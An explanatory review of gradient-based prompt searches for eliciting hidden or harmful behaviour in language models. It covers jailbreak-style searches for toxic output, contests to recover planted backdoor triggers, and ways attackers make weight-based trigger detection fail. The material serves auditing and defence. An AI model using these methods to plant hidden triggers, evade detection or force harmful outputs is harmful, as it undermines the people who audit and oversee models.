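GPT-4o, which was given the target word, beat all the gradient methods on a task about the model's output. Each item was a short story in which one sentence could be edited to make the target word a more likely ending. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the edit had to make the model call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO wrote an ungrammatical sentence containing "shingles" and "fever", which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. The measured score was correct, but the edit had little to do with the intended meaning. Gradients seem most useful when the cause of an activation is hard to guess, and less useful when a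 fluent writer can work out what to change.

### Small models where every prompt can be checked

In a large model, nobody knows the best possible prompt. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, trained small transformers on sequences of 0s and 1s, so they could measure all 64 possible six-token prompts. Each training sequence followed a hidden rule. For one model, the rule was the bias of a coin. For the other, it was a pair of probabilities for the next token, one used after a 0 and one after a 1.

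A well-trained model of this kind behaves as if it were inferring the rule from the prompt. Baker and colleagues used this behaviour to search for prompts without differentiating through the transformer. They had the transformer generate 5,000 long sequences and inferred the rules that the sequences seemed to follow. They then looked for a distribution of prompts that would make rules with the desired behaviour more probable, and converted it into a single prompt. This search still follows a gradient, but it differentiates a formula for the inferred rules instead of the transformer. Once the transformer has generated the sequences, the search doesn't need to run it again and can reuse them for any number of target behaviours.

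In one group of tasks, the goal was to find a prompt that would make the second model follow a particular rule. GCG's six-token prompts had an average rank between 5th and 16th out of 64, depending on the rule, while the new method's prompts usually averaged between 1st and 3rd. For the coin model, both methods found the best prompt every time.

These ranks don't show how much of GCG's poor performance comes from bad gradient estimates. With a two-token vocabulary, each position has only one possible swap, and Baker and colleagues tested it only if its gradient estimate was favourable. GCG could therefore stop because a good swap had an unfavourable estimate and was never tested, or because no single swap would have helped. Testing all six swaps directly would distinguish these cases.

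The advantage also reversed on one task. The aim was to make the second model continue with four correctly balanced brackets, with 0 standing for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one. The table gives the probability that it did so, averaged over ten runs.

| Prompt length | GCG | New method, more exact version |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 50 tokens | 0.61 | 0.01 |

At six tokens, 0.59 is the best possible result. The last token may explain the collapse at 50 tokens. For an ideal model, a prompt that alternates between 0 and 1 and ends in 1 gives a probability of about 0.93, because the model continues with 0101. If the prompt ends in 0, the model continues with 1010, which starts with a closing bracket, and the probability drops to about 0.02, close to the method's actual score. The method may therefore have found the right pattern but ended it on the wrong token, in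 which case a single measured swap would have recovered most of the lost probability. GCG's 0.61 is also well below 0.93, so neither method came close to the best prompt at this length.

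## Testing gradient search on inputs known to exist

When a gradient search for a harmful or hidden behaviour finds nothing, the model may be safe or the search may be weak. To find out which, researchers run the same search on cases where they know that an input triggers the behaviour. The gradient searches of early 2023 failed most of these tests. The best later ones almost always trigger the target behaviour, but often with a different input from the one the experimenters planted. Such a result shows what the model can do but doesn't identify the cause.

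### Masked gradients

Researchers first found this problem in image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after pixel changes too small for people to see. Gradient searches are good at finding these changes. A defence that stops the searches may look effective when it is only *masking* the gradients, making them flat or misleading while the bad inputs still exist.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it. Changing a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 has no effect because both round to 0.5, so the gradient is zero. Changing it to 0.56 does alter what the classifier receives, because 0.56 rounds to 0.6. The gradient therefore gives the search no direction, even though slightly larger changes can still fool the classifier.

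Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. By finding substitutes for the unusable gradients, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. With the six, the classifiers labelled at most 9% of the altered images correctly. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

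- A search that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- A search without gradients does better than one that uses them.
- The search sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image.
- Random sampling finds bad inputs where the gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

None of these signs should appear if the gradients are useful. For instance, a search with no limit on the changes should always succeed, because it could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Some researchers later treated the list as a complete test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it doesn't catch every case, so a defence that shows none of the signs may still have masked gradients.

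### Tests with a guaranteed solution

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a more direct check in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. Around a test image, they generate some images well inside the permitted range of changes and others at its edge. They then replace the defended classifier's last layer with a new one trained to separate the two groups, keeping the other layers. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every generated image at the edge is within the permitted range but has a different label from the test image, so a good search must find such an image.

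The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences used searches that failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger searches break the other two. Failing the test shows only that the original search gave no good evidence for the defence, not that the defence is bad.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, applied the idea to language models. They had tried two gradient searches on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic text. Even when the searches could change 30 tokens, they made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak, the researchers built harmless test cases with GPT-2.

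GPT-2 nearly always predicts "Obama" after the word "Barack", but if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", it may predict a closing bracket. Carlini and colleagues took many passages from Wikipedia and tried up to a million token sequences in front of each. They then chose continuations that were possible but had a probability of only about one in a million. A search passed the test if it found any sequence that produced the rare continuation.

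ARCA shortlists tokens using first-order gradient estimates and then measures the best ones, while GBDA uses gradients to adjust a smooth mixture of tokens. The table gives the percentage of tests each search passed, first with as many tokens as the known solution and then with more.

| Tokens the search could change | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 11.1 | 3.1 |
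| Twice as many | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Five times as many | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Ten times as many | 30.6 | 9.5 |

The tests consist only of cases that brute force had already solved, so its perfect score was guaranteed. If one sequence in a million works, a fresh random search of a million sequences would succeed about 63% of the time. That is still far more often than either gradient search succeeds, though random search probably takes many more runs of the model.

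In image classifiers, random sampling that beats a gradient search was one of the warning signs of masked gradients. Nobody had added a defence that could mask the gradients here, so a more likely cause is the long jump from one token to another, described in the previous section. Carlini and colleagues also searched for images instead of text, using models that accept both, and produced toxic output every time. This fits the explanation, because pixels can change by tiny amounts and the gradient stays accurate along the way. It doesn't prove that text with the same effect exists, because an image may put a model into a state that no text can. They could only conjecture that better text searches would succeed.

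### The same search with better settings

GCG, the prompt search from the previous section, appeared a month later. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 then tested it on *planted triggers*, phrases that someone has trained a model to answer with a chosen output. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 harmful outputs, such as dangerous terminal commands, with ten triggers for each. Contestants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

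*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports two scores from 0 to 1. One measures how closely the model's output matched the target, and the other measures how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones. Both are based on shared runs of words.

| Method | Match with target output | Match with planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
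| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The two GCG runs used the same basic algorithm, but one produced almost every target output and the other almost none. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes the work of the winning team, which later developed EPO. The organisers had trained the models to resist standard searches, including GCG. The team changed the quantity that GCG optimises and tuned its settings, which cut the average time per output from 120 seconds to 17. Someone who ran only the public version could easily have concluded that the training had made the models safe.

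### Different triggers with the same effect

The winning team's score for matching the planted triggers was no better than chance. Random sentences in a similar style would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share some words with the planted triggers by accident. Straznickas and colleagues report that the top teams reliably produced the target outputs, but that nobody identified the triggers the organisers had used.

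When the team started GCG from planted triggers in the smaller of the two models, it stayed at only about 33% of them. From the rest, it moved to a nearby prompt that made the target output more likely. Even a perfect search for the strongest prompt would therefore have missed the planted trigger about two-thirds of the time. The team tried other objectives that might favour the planted triggers, but none worked.

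The search is also unlikely to match a planted prompt by chance, because there are so many possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. If just one in 10³⁰ of them produced the target output, about 10¹⁷ prompts would work, and only ten of those would be planted.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that had more success with recovery. Rando, Croce and colleagues planted a different trigger in each of five versions of Llama-2 7B. Adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model comply. One team assumed that training had moved the embeddings of the trigger's tokens unusually far, so it compared the five models' token embeddings. It recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. This shortcut needs several models with the same origin, which an auditor rarely has.

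On the model whose trigger that team recovered exactly, another team's gradient-guided search found a stronger trigger that shared no tokens with the planted one. A separate model scored the answers, with lower scores meaning more harm. The average score was 3.2 without a trigger, −5.2 with the planted trigger and −7.1 with the new one. On another model, the best trigger any team found scored −7.0, while the planted one scored −12.0. Without the planted trigger for comparison, the teams could not have known how far their best trigger fell short.

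Finding a different trigger is still useful, because running the prompt proves that the model can produce the behaviour. But it doesn't prove that anyone planted the behaviour, since the prompt may exploit a weakness that the model had all along. Trying the same prompt on the model from before fine-tuning would help distinguish these cases. The prompt also doesn't show which phrase an attacker would use, so training the model to ignore it may leave the planted trigger working. For such reasons, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, add a separate verification stage to distinguish planted triggers from other strings that act like them.

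Some of the apparent misses may be variants of the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in two chat models with planted triggers, other trigger words not used in training also set off the behaviour. If training on one phrase makes similar phrases work too, testing the model's behaviour alone may not be enough to identify the original. Such variation can't easily explain a trigger that shares no token with the planted one.

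### Recovering triggers in newer tests

Short triggers are much easier to recover. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two search methods, CSO and ML, on four models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. Both methods found a one-token trigger in every run. For a two-token trigger, CSO recovered 14 to 19 out of 20 and ML recovered none. For a three-token trigger, CSO recovered 24 to 30 out of 30 and ML recovered 7 to 19. These totals apparently count each token over ten runs. Recovering a one-token trigger is weak evidence that a search method works well, because an auditor could find the trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary.

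Other methods avoid searching for prompts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts a base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. This measurement alone is nearly useless because it ranks tokens in much the same order for any two harmless fine-tuned versions of a model. Khilar therefore ranks tokens by how much the suspect model's values differ from those of several harmless versions. In 14 of 14 ordinary cases on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the planted trigger.

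However, an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained models to keep this measurement low, the method failed on all of them and the triggers still worked. The measurement also doesn't locate the mechanism behind the trigger. After Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looks for prompts related to the trigger by training a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, so the two models' activations should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. For eight models with planted behaviours, the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on a measure that is 1 for an ideal ranking and about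 0.02 or less for a random one. The pool of prompts included a few groups that Haselhorst and colleagues chose because they were close to the triggers, so an auditor with a different pool might do worse.

A good test needs clean models, without triggers, as well as models with planted ones, because otherwise it can't reveal false alarms. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that false alarms remained a problem throughout a large US research programme. Planted triggers may also differ from faults that arise by accident, so *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes them as a basic sanity check.

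### Where exhaustive search ends

If the input is short enough, researchers can test every possibility. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten *reward models*, which stand in for human preferences by scoring a language model's answers during training. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. This took about 256,000 scores for a model based on Gemma and 128,000 for one based on Llama 3.

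The ranking is complete, so a researcher knows that no single token scores higher than the one at the top. It also includes answers that nobody would have thought to test. Two models from the same developer had very different rankings. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and the other to "freedom". Both ranked some words for minority groups among the worst answers, although the question had nothing to do with those groups.

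There are too many longer answers to score them all. If scoring all 256,000 single tokens took one minute, scoring every two-token answer would take about six months, and every three-token answer about 125,000 years. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a modified version of GCG on one of the Gemma models, because the original tends to get stuck in loops on very short texts. This search found answers of a few tokens that scored above 9, about twice the score of the best single token.

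Nobody knows how close these answers are to the best possible ones. Without the one-word limit, searches for the best thing ever from two different starting texts ended at scores of 9.68 and 9.34. Each score is a lower bound on the best possible score, but neither search rules out a much higher one. Running GCG on one-token answers would show how often it finds the known best token. Even if it always did, that would be weak evidence about longer answers, where improving the score may require changing several tokens together.
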